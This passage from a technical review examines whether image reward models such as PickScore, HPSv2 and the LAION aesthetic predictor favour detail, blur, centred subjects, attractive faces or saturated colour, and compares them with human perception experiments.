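Ba and colleagues avoid this problem in an appendix test, where they gave six generators the short and expanded versions of 800 prompts and compared the average scores. Each cell shows how much the average changed when the generator used the expanded prompt. T and L are the paper's labels for two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They attribute the falls in score to lower similarity between text and picture, so they presumably scored both pictures against the short prompt.

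| Generator | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | LAION predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.027 | −0.266 | −0.294 | +0.285 |
| SDXL | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.064 | +0.411 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5-T | −0.014 | −0.041 | −0.022 | +0.225 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5-L | −0.022 | −0.083 | −0.097 | +0.301 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | −0.014 | −0.081 | −0.082 | +0.252 |
| FLUX.1-dev | −0.007 | −0.015 | −0.122 | +0.204 |

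HPSv2 scores also fell for all six generators, by 0.003 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 0.001 for the other five. The paper reports scores to three decimal places, so 0.001 is the smallest change it can show.

This is the best evidence for the paper's claim, because every scorer that takes the prompt moved in the predicted direction for every generator. But the effect is mostly small. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a fall of 0.022 in the average PickScore implies that 49.5% of people would choose the refined picture, and a fall of 0.122 implies 47%. Only Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows a clear difference, at 43%. Individual pairs can change more than the averages do, and again no one asked people which pictures they preferred.

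ImageReward and PickScore fell most for the oldest of the six generators, which doesn't fit the theory well. Ba and colleagues expect the penalty to appear when strong generators fill a picture with detail. A weak generator may lose part of the original request when it receives a long prompt. A lower score would then be justified, because the picture matches the short prompt less well.

Expanded prompts don't only add detail. One example in the paper asks for a gradient background, cinematic post-processing and 8K resolution. A gradient background could make the picture plainer by replacing a room full of objects. Adding one object at a time while keeping the rest of the picture fixed would be a cleaner test of content richness.

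### File size after training

Ba and colleagues also used compressed file size to estimate how much information their trained generators put into a picture. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already used JPEG file size as a training reward, using "compressibility" for the reward that favours small files and "incompressibility" for the one that favours large files. Ba and colleagues label their results "JPEG Compressibility" but treat higher numbers as better, so the numbers are evidently file sizes, probably in kilobytes.

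They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on HP, on CLIP and on ICT, another scorer of their own. ICT is meant to rise as a picture shows more of the prompt, then stop at 1. Its training labels for ordinary pictures follow this rule, where θ is a threshold:

min( CLIP(v, t)/θ, 1 )

Once a picture reaches the threshold, a higher CLIP score earns nothing more. The refined pictures always receive a label of 1. These are the average results on Parti-Prompts, a public set of test prompts:

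| Generator | JPEG size | LAION score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 374.8 | 6.307 |
| Large Turbo, trained on HP | 334.9 | 6.448 |
| Large Turbo, trained on ICT | 321.4 | 6.285 |
| Large Turbo, untrained | 313.1 | 6.293 |
| Large Turbo, trained on CLIP | 280.0 | 5.175 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 270.6 | 6.436 |

Training on HP made the files 7% larger, and training on CLIP made them 11% smaller. However, training on CLIP also cut the generator's average score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right numbers and colours, from 0.69 to 0.13. The smaller files may come from this damage to the generator rather than from a preference for simple pictures.

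The table also leaves out the versions trained on HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, the scorers whose supposed bias against detail motivated the paper. The result for HP shows that training on one scorer can increase file size, but not that training on the others reduces it.

The LAION score also does not simply follow file size. FLUX.1-dev has the smallest files and nearly the highest LAION score, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has the largest files and a lower score.

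Ba and colleagues report that training on PickScore added detail and that training on HPSv2 added very little, which contradicts Yuan and colleagues. Their only evidence for these two reward models is a description of example pictures.

The two training methods may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues picked the best and worst of 16 finished pictures, which could differ in their layout and number of objects. Ba and colleagues passed gradients back through only the last three of eight generation steps, when the layout is mostly settled and texture is still changing. PickScore could therefore reward finer texture while also favouring fewer objects. That would explain both results, but neither study tests it. It is also somewhat at odds with the FLUX.1-dev experiment by Shen, Li and colleagues, in which annotators most often marked the version trained on PickScore at the late stages as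 too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail.

### Blurring a picture and scoring it again

Direct edits give clearer evidence about sharpness. For *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) blurred pictures from Pick-a-Pic and tested whether scorers preferred the originals. They made 350 pairs with defocus blur and 350 with motion blur. Another 421 pairs tested distortion, using pictures in which an inpainting model had badly redrawn a face, limb or object.

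The published averages combine blur and distortion. The first column excludes ties, meaning pairs whose scores differed by less than a set margin. The second column counts them as errors.

| Scorer | Ties excluded | Ties counted as errors |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 93.5% | 67.3% |
| LAION predictor | 92.5% | 69.6% |
| PickScore | 89.6% | 83.8% |
| ImageReward | 81.8% | 63.5% |
| CLIP | 68.4% | 34.4% |

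The averages combine blur and distortion, but they still give a minimum accuracy for blur. Two of the five categories are blur and three are distortion. Assuming the average weights the categories equally, a scorer's blur accuracy would be lowest if it got every distortion pair right and made all its errors on blur. Even then, HPSv2.1 would have preferred the sharp picture in at least 84% of the untied blur pairs, the LAION predictor in 81% and PickScore in 74%. The averages for ImageReward and CLIP are too low to give a useful minimum.

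The second column is harder to interpret because the same margin may be small for PickScore but large for HPSv2.1. Chen and colleagues found that as they raised the margin, PickScore stayed accurate while HPSv2.1's accuracy dropped sharply.

Reward models may prefer sharp pictures to blurred ones partly because blur can make the subject hard to recognise, which also weakens the match to the prompt. That preference doesn't mean that extra sharpening would keep raising the score. To test this, researchers would need to sharpen a good picture in steps until bright halos appear along the edges, then score each version.

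The strength of the blur matters as well. Lens blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using a bell-shaped curve of width σ. For stripes that repeat every p pixels, it multiplies their strength by

exp( −2π²σ² / p² )

On a 1024-pixel square image, a Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel leaves stripes with a period of 4 pixels at 29% of their strength. But a scorer with a 224-pixel input never receives stripes that fine. The finest it can receive have a period of 9.1 pixels and keep 79% of their strength, so the score may barely change. With σ = 4, those 9.1-pixel stripes keep only 2%, so the scorer loses detail it could otherwise have received.

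### Resolution, noise and newer scorers

PickScore and HPSv2 shrink images to 224 pixels before scoring them, which makes a 1024-pixel picture and a 512-pixel copy of it almost identical. The larger file therefore can't earn a noticeably higher score through resolution alone. A higher-resolution generator can still score better if it draws larger features more accurately.

Resizing also weakens noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels adds about 500 to the variance of the Laplacian, so the file appears much sharper by that measure. Shrinking the picture from 1024 to 224 pixels averages about 21 pixels into each new one, which reduces the noise to a standard deviation of about 1.1. For HPSv3's larger input, it would be about 2.2. Researchers testing a scorer's response to noise should therefore add the noise after resizing.

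*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a scorer trained on about five million pairs of votes from the Arena Leaderboard, a public ranking of generators. To make the scorer less dependent on low-level statistics, its developers randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures and added noise to each pixel. These changes make such statistics less reliable clues to which picture people chose, so the scorer gains less by using them. However, strong noise could also hide fine texture that people did care about. Comparing how scorers trained with and without these changes rate edited pictures would show how well the method works.

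*Position* (2025), a paper about how reward models narrow artistic style, found that HPSv3 strongly favoured clean generated images over deliberately unpolished photographs of the same content. However, the two groups also differ in source and style, so the result doesn't establish that HPSv3 prefers smooth surfaces. HPSv3 is a good candidate for a direct test because it takes larger inputs than the 224-pixel scorers. Blurring only the patterns that repeat every 4.6 to 9.1 pixels in a 1024-pixel square image would remove texture that HPSv3 receives and those scorers don't.

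Added detail can also be incorrect. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests scorers on a small set of image pairs in which people had identified one picture with visible structural faults and one without. None of the scorers consistently scored the faultless picture higher, and UnifiedReward, a vision-language scorer, often gave both pictures exactly the same score. A generator trained on such a scorer could add intricate but malformed objects with little or no drop in its score.

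## Do centred subjects, faces and blurred backgrounds raise the score?

The LAION predictor tends to score realistic landscapes, street scenes and portraits above abstract art and museum objects. The image-generation company Krea claims that it also favours blurred backgrounds, but no study discussed here tests this by blurring only the background and rescoring the picture. The studies also don't measure how a reward model's score changes when only the subject's position changes.

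### What the LAION predictor scores highly

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined the predictor's scores on three collections: LAION-Aesthetics, about 1.2 billion web images scoring at least 4.5; 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York; and 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. They counted 6.5 and above as a high score because researchers often train generators on the roughly 625,000 web images in that range.

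These are the WikiArt results for six genres, with percentages calculated from the published counts:

| Genre | Pictures | Median score | Share scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 3.8% |
| Nude painting | 1,923 | 5.45 | 0.2% |
| Illustration | 1,902 | 5.36 | 0.6% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% |

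Two French painters of city scenes, Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, may account for the cityscapes' lead. Of their 384 pictures, 376 scored at least 6.5. If WikiArt classes all 384 as cityscapes, only 3.9% of the other cityscapes scored that high, about the same share as for landscapes.

The table doesn't suggest that a person in the picture is enough to raise the score. Portraits and landscapes have nearly the same median, and nude paintings, which also show people, rarely reach 6.5. Taylor and colleagues also looked at a small random sample from each score range in all three collections. People were the main subject in 20 of the 30 sampled pictures that scored between 5.5 and 6.5, but in only 7 of the 27 that scored at least 6.5 and 10 of the 40 that scored below 5.5.

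A centred subject doesn't guarantee a high score either, to judge by the museum's collection. Museums usually photograph a vase or a statue in the middle of the frame against a plain backdrop. Yet the 30,011 Greek and Roman images had a median score of only 4.29, and none reached 6.5. The median for European paintings was 5.73. The predictor might still score a centred vase above an off-centre one, but the audit didn't measure the subject's position.

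The training data could have biased the predictor towards conventional composition. About 60% of its 428,632 training images came from an online photography contest, where each picture received an average of about 210 ratings. As Taylor and colleagues point out, the researchers who collected the contest data found that voters disagreed most about unconventional pictures. But the predictor learned only the mean rating. If half the voters give an oddly framed photograph 9 and the other half give it 3, its mean is 6, the same as for one that every voter gives 6.

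### Krea's claim about blurred backgrounds

Krea (2025) released FLUX.1 Krea, an open image generator designed to avoid the polished look of many AI images. In its post about the model, the company described the LAION predictor as highly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. Krea doesn't appear to have published measurements of this bias. A detailed summary of the post, *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, includes a picture after the claim but no numbers.

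The audit offers some support for the part about women. Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of web images above and below 6.5, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log( P(word and high score) / ( P(word) × P(high score) ) )

The value is zero if a word is as common among high-scoring images as chance would predict. Among the identity terms tested, it was highest for "woman" and "women", while captions mentioning men were less likely than chance to belong to high-scoring images. But captions are an imperfect guide to what a picture shows, since many photographs of women have captions that don't mention a woman.

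When Chen and colleagues blurred whole pictures, the LAION predictor preferred the sharp original in at least 81% of the untied pairs. It therefore doesn't reward blur across a whole picture, though it could still reward a sharp subject in front of a blurred background. On WikiArt, Impressionist paintings had a median score of 5.89 and Realist ones 5.87, so loose brushwork doesn't seem to lower the score much. However, the predictor's small input size hides some of that brushwork.

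In the later *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues argue that aesthetic and image-quality filters may class a blurry image as low quality even when the motion blur or softness is deliberate. A predictor that favours blurred backgrounds can also do this, since a portrait with a blurred garden behind the face has a sharp subject, while a photograph of a running dog may have no sharp area at all.

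Background blur is also easier for a scorer to detect than fine texture, because it removes detail coarse enough to remain visible after the image is reduced to 224 pixels. In a 1024-pixel square image, a Gaussian blur with σ = 20 pixels reduces the contrast of stripes with a 40-pixel period to less than 1% of its original value. Without the blur, those stripes would still be clearly visible at 224 pixels.

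Still, blurred backgrounds could be common among high-scoring pictures even if the predictor ignored them. Taylor and colleagues found that the 25 most common websites supplied about 36% of the whole LAION-Aesthetics dataset, while the 25 most common among pictures scoring at least 6.5 supplied about 52% of those pictures. The sites that appeared only in the high-scoring list were mainly places where independent artists and photographers share or sell work, such as SmugMug and 500px. Photographers often use a wide aperture to blur the background of a portrait, but they also tend to choose good light and a clear subject. Pictures with blurred backgrounds may therefore score highly because of their light rather than the blur.

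To separate these explanations, a researcher could take a picture that is sharp throughout, outline the subject and blur only the rest:

new picture = M × original + (1 − M) × blurred copy

M is 1 on the subject and 0 on the background. The researcher would blur the background in increasing steps and score each version, then repeat the test with the subject blurred and the background sharp. If the predictor favours blurred backgrounds, its score should rise as the background blur increases, at least up to some strength.

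### Edited faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited faces rather than backgrounds and rescored the pictures. They took 100 portraits, each 256 by 256 pixels, from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes such as "young", "wearing hat" and "blurry". They edited the portraits with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and redraws it from that list. Changing the list in a particular direction makes an attribute stronger or weaker.

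They changed each attribute of each portrait by four random amounts between −0.5 and 0.5, which gave 100 × 40 × 4 = 16,000 pictures. They ran seven scorers on all of them: the LAION predictor, CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS (another network trained on human choices). They gave the prompt "a photo of a face" to the scorers that need one. For each attribute, they computed the correlation between edit strength and score.

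Attractiveness was the attribute that correlated most strongly with the score for four of the seven scorers (PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3), with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68.

Blur is the only one of the 40 attributes that describes the photograph rather than the person. The paper lists the five strongest correlations for each of the seven scorers, and blur is never among them. Its correlation, positive or negative, can therefore be no stronger than the fifth on each list. That limit is 0.27 for ImageReward and CLIP, 0.31 for the LAION predictor, 0.32 for MPS, 0.37 for HPSv3, 0.41 for HPSv2.1 and 0.51 for PickScore.

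Despite these limits, there could still be a real effect, especially with PickScore. The blur edits may also have worked poorly. A network needs labelled examples to learn how to change an attribute, and only about 114 of CelebA-HQ's 30,000 pictures (0.38%) are labelled as blurry. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may alter other aspects of a picture's appearance and quality, so even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that blur alone was responsible.

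The experiment can't settle whether centred subjects, faces or blurred backgrounds raise the score. The blur attribute applies to the whole photograph, not just the background, and CelebA-HQ portraits all place the face in almost the same position. Every picture contains a face, so the results don't show whether adding one to a scene raises the score. Researchers could test this by scoring the same street or garden with and without a person, using a prompt that fits both versions.

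### Crops of the same photograph

Comparing crops of one photograph better isolates the effect of framing, because the light, camera and scene stay the same. *CropReward* (2026) tests several existing scorers, including HPSv3 and EditReward, which scores edited images, against people's rankings of such crops. Its test collection, CropBench, includes portraits and general scenes. In both categories, a simple geometric calculation agreed with people more closely, on every measure, than any existing scorer not retrained on CropBench.

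The calculation uses crops that experts had drawn on the same photograph. For each one, it finds the overlap with the crop under test, then takes the average:

overlap = area inside both crops / area inside at least one of them

Two crops of 600 × 600 pixels, one 100 pixels to the right of the other, share 500 × 600 of the 700 × 600 pixels they cover together, so their overlap is 0.71. The calculation doesn't use the contents of the picture.

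However, it starts from the experts' own choices for that photograph, which HPSv3 never receives. The result shows that existing scorers miss much of what people want from a crop, but it doesn't show whether the scorers favour centred subjects. Of the three reward models, EditReward came closest to people's rankings on most measures. The paper suggests this may be because EditReward takes both the original photograph and the crop as input.

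Cropping also changes several things at once. Trimming the left side of a photograph moves the subject closer to the left edge, makes it larger relative to the frame and may remove a distracting lamp post. To test position alone, a program could cut several 1024-pixel squares from a much larger photograph of a boat on open water. The boat would be the same size in every square, but in the centre of one and near the edge of another.

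*Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), which summarises Krea's findings, reports that training on a mixture of people's different tastes led to simple symmetrical compositions. This finding is about the pictures a trained generator produces, and the summary gives no scores for symmetrical and asymmetrical versions of the same scene.

### Why an off-centre subject might score lower

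A scorer might also recognise centred subjects more easily. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that most pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, have their main object in the middle. It measures this by averaging the following value over the objects and pictures in each class:

centredness = 1 − max( |horizontal distance|, |vertical distance| )

The distances run from the centre of the picture to the centre of the object. If they are fractions of the picture's width and height, a centred object gets 1 and an object centred on a corner gets 0.5. A network trained mostly on centred objects may identify off-centre ones less reliably, and a scorer built on it could then underrate how well they match the prompt. But *Corner Cases* studies classifiers trained on ImageNet, whereas CLIP was trained on captioned web images, so this is only a reason to test the scorers.

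The central crop that some scoring software applies to pictures that aren't square could have the same effect. This is a hypothesis, since none of the studies here tests it, but the geometry is simple. In a wide picture, the share of the subject's width that remains after the crop is

share = ( H/2 − d + s/2 ) / s

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. H is the height of the picture, s is the width of the subject, and d is the horizontal distance between the subject's centre and the picture's centre. For a person 300 pixels wide in a picture of 1344 by 768 pixels, the results are:

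| Position of the person | d, in pixels | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| In the centre | 0 | 100% |
| A third of the way across | 224 | 100% |
| On the edge of the central square | 384 | 50% |
| Against the edge of the picture | 522 | 4% |

The crop doesn't cut off any of a person standing a third of the way across the image, a position photographers often recommend. It removes part of the person only when d exceeds 234 pixels, and the loss then grows quickly.

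In tall pictures, the crop can remove the subject's head. A full-length portrait of 768 by 1344 pixels loses its top 288 pixels, so a head between 50 and 250 pixels from the top is cut out entirely. For the prompt "a smiling woman in a red coat", the score could fall because the smile is missing, even if the scorer has no preference about framing.

Researchers could distinguish the effect of the crop from a preference for centred subjects by scoring the same wide pictures twice, once with the central crop and once with padding that keeps the whole scene. If the crop is responsible, the score should fall only in the cropped version, and only when the person in the example is more than 234 pixels from the centre. If the score also falls as the person moves sideways in a square picture, which loses nothing to the crop, the scorer itself must be the cause.

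## Do people share these preferences?

People like strong colour only up to a point. In experiments with photographs, ratings rise as a picture goes from grey to its original colours, usually peak at or slightly above the original, and fall once the colours look artificial. There is some evidence that people also like slightly more contrast than the original photograph had, but very little evidence about sharpness or busy compositions. None of these experiments involved reward models, but they give an idea of how a model's scores would have to rise and fall to match people's ratings.

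### From grey to full colour

*The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images* (Lin, Mottaghi and Shams, 2023) reports three experiments with 33 people each, mostly students aged about 20. The experiments used 400 photographs from a standard collection for research on emotion, half pleasant (couples, landscapes) and half unpleasant (dangerous animals, bloody fights). Each person saw two versions of every photograph, about 24 hours apart and for one second each, and rated each version from −100 (very unpleasant) to 100 (very pleasant).

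| Altered version | Photographs | Original | Altered | Difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, online | Pleasant | 33.3 | 23.2 | +10.0 | 1.10 |
| Grey, online | Unpleasant | −42.6 | −40.9 | −1.7 | −0.63 |
| Grey, in the lab | Pleasant | 29.5 | 22.3 | +7.2 | 1.22 |
| Grey, in the lab | Unpleasant | −35.4 | −34.0 | −1.3 | −0.51 |
| Half saturation, online | Pleasant | 30.8 | 29.0 | +1.9 | 0.79 |
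| Half saturation, online | Unpleasant | −36.5 | −37.0 | +0.5 | 0.42 |

The effect size is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across participants, so it reflects how consistent people's preferences were as well as how strong. Halving the saturation of a pleasant photograph lowered its rating by less than 2 points on a 200-point scale. But an effect size of 0.79 implies that nearly four in five participants rated the originals higher on average, if the differences are normally distributed. No participant reported noticing the change in saturation.

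Half saturation seems to give most of the benefit of full colour. In the online experiments, going from grey to full colour added 10.0 points to pleasant photographs, but going from half to full saturation added only 1.9. If the two groups of students were alike, going from grey to half saturation produced more than four-fifths of the gain.

People disliked the unpleasant photographs more in colour than in grey, so colour doesn't improve every picture. But they disliked the half-saturated versions slightly more than the originals. Lin and colleagues suggest that the presence of colour strengthens whatever emotion a picture causes, while extra saturation adds a little pleasure regardless of the subject. The evidence for the saturation effect is a difference of half a point, which only just passed their significance threshold.

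*Guidance Matters* cites this work for the claim that people often prefer "gorgeous colors", and links that preference to the highly saturated images that generators make at large guidance scales. But none of the three experiments included a version more saturated than the original photograph. The experiments show that people dislike losing colour, but they can't show whether people like added colour or at what point they stop liking it.

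### Where liking peaks

Experiments that go above the original saturation do usually find a peak. In 2009, Kuijsters, IJsselsteijn and colleagues, in *Influence of Chroma variations on Naturalness and Image Quality of Stereoscopic Images*, showed 20 people two photographs at six levels of chroma. Chroma is a measure of colour strength in CIELAB, a colour system in which equal distances are meant to look about equally different:

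C = √(a² + b²)

Here *a* runs from green to red, *b* runs from blue to yellow, and grey has a chroma of 0. The researchers multiplied the chroma of every pixel by 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.4 or 1.8 and kept its hue and lightness the same, except where the screen couldn't display the result.

On a standard screen, multiplying by 1.2 turns the dull red (200, 100, 100) into about (212, 91, 94), a change that is easy to miss. Multiplying by 1.8 turns it into about (244, 52, 77), which is obviously different. The colour's HSV saturation rises from 0.50 to 0.57 in the first case and to 0.79 in the second.

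Average quality ratings were highest at 1.2, and naturalness ratings were highest at 1. Both were lower at 1.8 and when the researchers removed colour. The steps are coarse, so quality ratings could peak anywhere between about 1 and 1.4.

The evidence that ratings fall at high chroma is much better than the evidence that people want more colour than the original has. The experiment used a screen that could show pictures flat or with depth. For the flat pictures, the difference between the quality and naturalness ratings didn't change significantly with chroma (p = 0.89). It did for the pictures with depth, but chroma explained only about 0.1% of the variation in that difference.

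Older experiments found preferences in the same direction. Fedorovskaya, Blommaert and de Ridder (1993), in *Perceptual Quality of Color Images of Natural Scenes*, concluded that people generally prefer a picture somewhat more colourful than the original. De Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya (1995), in *Naturalness and image quality*, had ten people rate quality and naturalness separately, and found a small but systematic preference for colours that the same people rated as somewhat unnatural.

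*Naturalness and Image Quality* (De Ridder, 1996) also varied lightness. Quality always rose and then fell as average saturation increased. The preference for slightly unnatural colour was clearest at the original lightness and faded as the pictures got darker. A scorer that gave a fixed bonus for saturation would therefore be wrong for a night scene even if it were right for a sunny one. The three studies share authors, though, so they are not fully independent.

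Kumakura, Schmid and colleagues (2019) reported an exception in *Subjective evaluation of natural high‐saturated images on a wide gamut display*. They found each viewer's preferred level of chroma, then went beyond it on a screen with an unusually wide range of colours. The viewers' ratings of how pleasant and how arousing the pictures were did not fall. One possible reason is that a wider range allows stronger colours before clipping occurs. On an ordinary screen, which can't display very strong colours, different shades of a red flower may all become the same red and the petals lose their detail. Viewers may also rate pleasantness less strictly than quality, since a picture can be enjoyable and still look badly processed.

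### Why there should be a peak at all

Yendrikhovski, Blommaert and de Ridder (1998), in *Perceptually optimal color reproduction*, propose that people judge the colours of a picture by two things, how natural they look and how colourful they are. Lin and colleagues describe the model as a weighted sum:

quality = w × naturalness + (1 − w) × colourfulness

Suppose that multiplying chroma by k gives a naturalness of 1 − (k − 1)² and a colourfulness of k. These curves are only an illustration. Naturalness is then highest at k = 1, but quality is highest at

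k = 1 + (1 − w) / (2w)

A viewer who gives naturalness a weight of 0.7 likes the picture best at k = 1.21, and one who gives it a weight of 0.5 likes it best at k = 1.5. Near the original, adding colour barely reduces naturalness, so quality peaks at a higher k than naturalness does. If a scorer had learned about colourfulness but not naturalness, its scores would keep rising as colour was added.

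Kuijsters and colleagues offer a related explanation. Stronger colours are further apart, which makes objects easier to tell from each other and the picture more useful. This also predicts that people shouldn't like changes of hue, because shifting every hue in the same direction doesn't move the colours further apart.

People don't like colour tints. De Ridder and colleagues found that ratings of quality and naturalness both dropped as soon as hues departed from the original, and that hue mattered more than chroma. In an earlier experiment summarised by Kuijsters and colleagues, researchers made the white of a picture warmer or cooler, and both ratings again fell together. If HPSv2 does favour red tints and PickScore purple ones, as Shen, Li and colleagues claim, people don't share those preferences, at least for photographs of natural scenes. Favouring these tints would be a clearer fault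 than favouring saturation.

### Contrast, sharpness and complexity

The most useful experiment on contrast used black-and-white photographs, so raising the contrast couldn't also strengthen the colours. According to Kuijsters and colleagues, people preferred more contrast than the original had, although they realised that the result looked somewhat unnatural, as with chroma. A scorer that gives a small bonus for slightly raised contrast therefore isn't necessarily overrating it.

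People would be expected to prefer a sharp photograph to a blurred copy, and a scorer that does the same isn't exaggerating their preference. The more important question is how much extra sharpening people like. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* describes an experiment that compared original photographs with versions of low sharpness, low saturation or low contrast, and reports that people took higher saturation as a sign of higher quality. Such an experiment can show whether people dislike these reductions, but like the three experiments by Lin and colleagues, it can't show at what level above the original people's preference would peak.

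Scorers are more likely to understate people's preferences for the finest texture than to exaggerate them. On a desktop monitor with 0.25 mm pixels, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels are 1 mm apart. From 60 cm away, that is about 10 cycles per degree of vision, which a person with normal eyesight sees easily if the stripes have reasonable contrast. Stripes that fine in a 1024-pixel square picture never reach the 224-pixel scorers or HPSv3. An annotator may reject a picture because the skin looks like plastic, but training can then only link that choice to features still present in the scorer's input, such as colour or lighting.

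There is little evidence on complexity, and it comes from websites. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* reports a study in which people preferred websites with low complexity, high symmetry, blue hues and medium to high saturation. The preference for low complexity is closer to the simple compositions that Yuan and colleagues attribute to PickScore than to the intricate ones they attribute to HPSv2. But people have to read and navigate a website, so clutter causes problems there that it doesn't cause in a picture of a market.

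### Differences between pictures and between viewers

The best level of colour also depends on the picture. Kalenova, Toivanen and Bochko found that each scene they varied had one version of highest quality, which was close to the original for some scenes and clearly different from it for others. Kumakura and colleagues found that whether people preferred the original or a more saturated version depended on how strong the original's colours were.

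This may be partly because people don't give every part of a picture equal weight. In *Color Enhancement of Digital Images by Experts and Preference Judgments by Observers* (2006), experts improved photographs to their own taste, and untrained observers then chose between the versions. The observers looked mainly at familiar natural colours such as sky, skin and grass. A saturation edit that suits a blue sky can turn a face orange, so liking probably peaks at a lower saturation for portraits than for landscapes. Mean saturation can't capture this because it gives skin and wall pixels equal weight.

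Colour preferences also depend on context. In *Contextual decoupling in color preference*, people rated the interiors of makerspaces (shared workshops) and liked the most intense colour treatment less than several moderate ones. People may want calmer colours in a room where they work than in a picture they look at for a second.

Most of these studies had few viewers, and the viewers were rather similar. Nine of the 20 people in the chroma experiment by Kuijsters and colleagues worked for Philips Research, and the other eleven were students there. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* describes a general liking for saturated colours among Western adults, provided the colour isn't "too vivid". Other groups might have a similar curve, but its peak could well be somewhere else.

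Differences between viewers also limit what a scorer can learn. Suppose half of all annotators always choose the more vivid of two pictures and the other half always choose the more muted one. The vivid picture wins 50% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Vividness would then appear to have no effect on the scores, even though it decided every annotator's choices.

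### What the training choices contain

The GPT-4 ratings that Yuan and colleagues collected for 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training data cover colour and brightness as well as composition.

| Dataset | Property | Winners | Losers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 (HPSv2) | Colour | 42.34 | 38.27 | +4.07 |
| HPDv2 (HPSv2) | Composition | 45.21 | 41.56 | +3.65 |
| HPDv2 (HPSv2) | Brightness | 40.64 | 39.24 | +1.41 |
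| Pick-a-Pic (PickScore) | Colour | 43.94 | 44.14 | −0.19 |
| Pick-a-Pic (PickScore) | Composition | 46.14 | 45.90 | +0.25 |
| Pick-a-Pic (PickScore) | Brightness | 42.42 | 42.42 | +0.01 |

The HPDv2 gaps are a plausible source of what HPSv2 rewards, but the Pick-a-Pic gaps don't explain a preference for muted images. Yuan and colleagues present the Pick-a-Pic gaps as a natural explanation for PickScore's "opposite tendency", but those gaps are close to zero, and the opposite of HPSv2's data would be gaps of about −4. With gaps close to zero, we would expect PickScore to neither reward nor penalise the three properties on average. That would be enough to make PickScore look muted next to HPSv2 in the inpainting results.

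Yuan and colleagues don't give margins of error for the gaps, but one can estimate them. If the difference between winner and loser varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error over 1,000 pairs is

20 / √1000 = 0.63

The colour and composition gaps in HPDv2 would then be about six standard errors from zero, and the brightness gap a little over two. The Pick-a-Pic colour gap would have a 95% interval from about −1.4 to 1.0. A smaller standard deviation would make all of these estimates more precise.

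Even the largest gap, 4.07, needn't mean that colour decides many choices. Assuming the same standard deviation and a normal distribution, a gap of that size means that people chose the picture GPT-4 rated higher for colour in about 58% of pairs.

On average, GPT-4 rated HPDv2's winners lower than Pick-a-Pic's losers for all three properties. If GPT-4 used its scale in the same way for both datasets, HPDv2's winners aren't especially vivid, and the gap between its winners and losers exists because the losers are drab. HPSv2 may therefore have learned from this data that drab pictures lose, but much less about what happens when colours become garish. People's ratings also rise over that lower range. HPSv2's scores would diverge from them if the scores kept rising beyond the range of the training pictures, where people's ratings fall. This is a guess about why HPSv2 favours vivid colours, but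 researchers could check it by measuring the saturation of the training pictures.

### Who chose, and for what reason

Pick-a-Pic's users judged pictures for their own prompts, while HPDv2's annotators presumably judged pictures for other people's. Someone who typed "harbour at dawn" while picturing fog will reject a bright orange sunset, but an annotator who sees only those words may well prefer it. Annotators know less about what the prompt's author wanted, so they have more reason to judge by general appeal.

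The LAION predictor succeeds on HPDv2 and fails on Pick-a-Pic, which fits this account. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on GPT-4's assessment of colour.

A near-zero gap in Pick-a-Pic could also hide strong preferences that cancel out. If users want muted colours for a harbour and vivid ones for a carnival, the preferred and rejected images will have similar average saturation. PickScore takes the prompt as input, so it could learn both preferences. It would then favour neither muted nor vivid colours on average, but would still favour one or the other for a given prompt.

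Differences in generator quality could also produce the HPDv2 gaps. Suppose the better of two generators wins 70% of their comparisons for reasons unrelated to colour, and its pictures have colour ratings 10 points higher. The average gap between winners and losers is then

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points

which is almost exactly the gap in HPDv2. A better match to the prompt could have the same effect if the pictures that match better also tend to be more colourful.

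GPT-4 may also add to the gap, because a rater who finds a picture good overall often gives it higher marks for everything. All three HPDv2 gaps are positive, which is consistent with this. In a separate test on 500 pairs of inpainted pictures, Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose the same picture as volunteers 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore. This supports using GPT-4 to judge which picture is better overall, but it doesn't show that its colour rating measures colour rather than overall quality.

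A fairer analysis would measure saturation from the pixels and estimate its effect together with the other causes:

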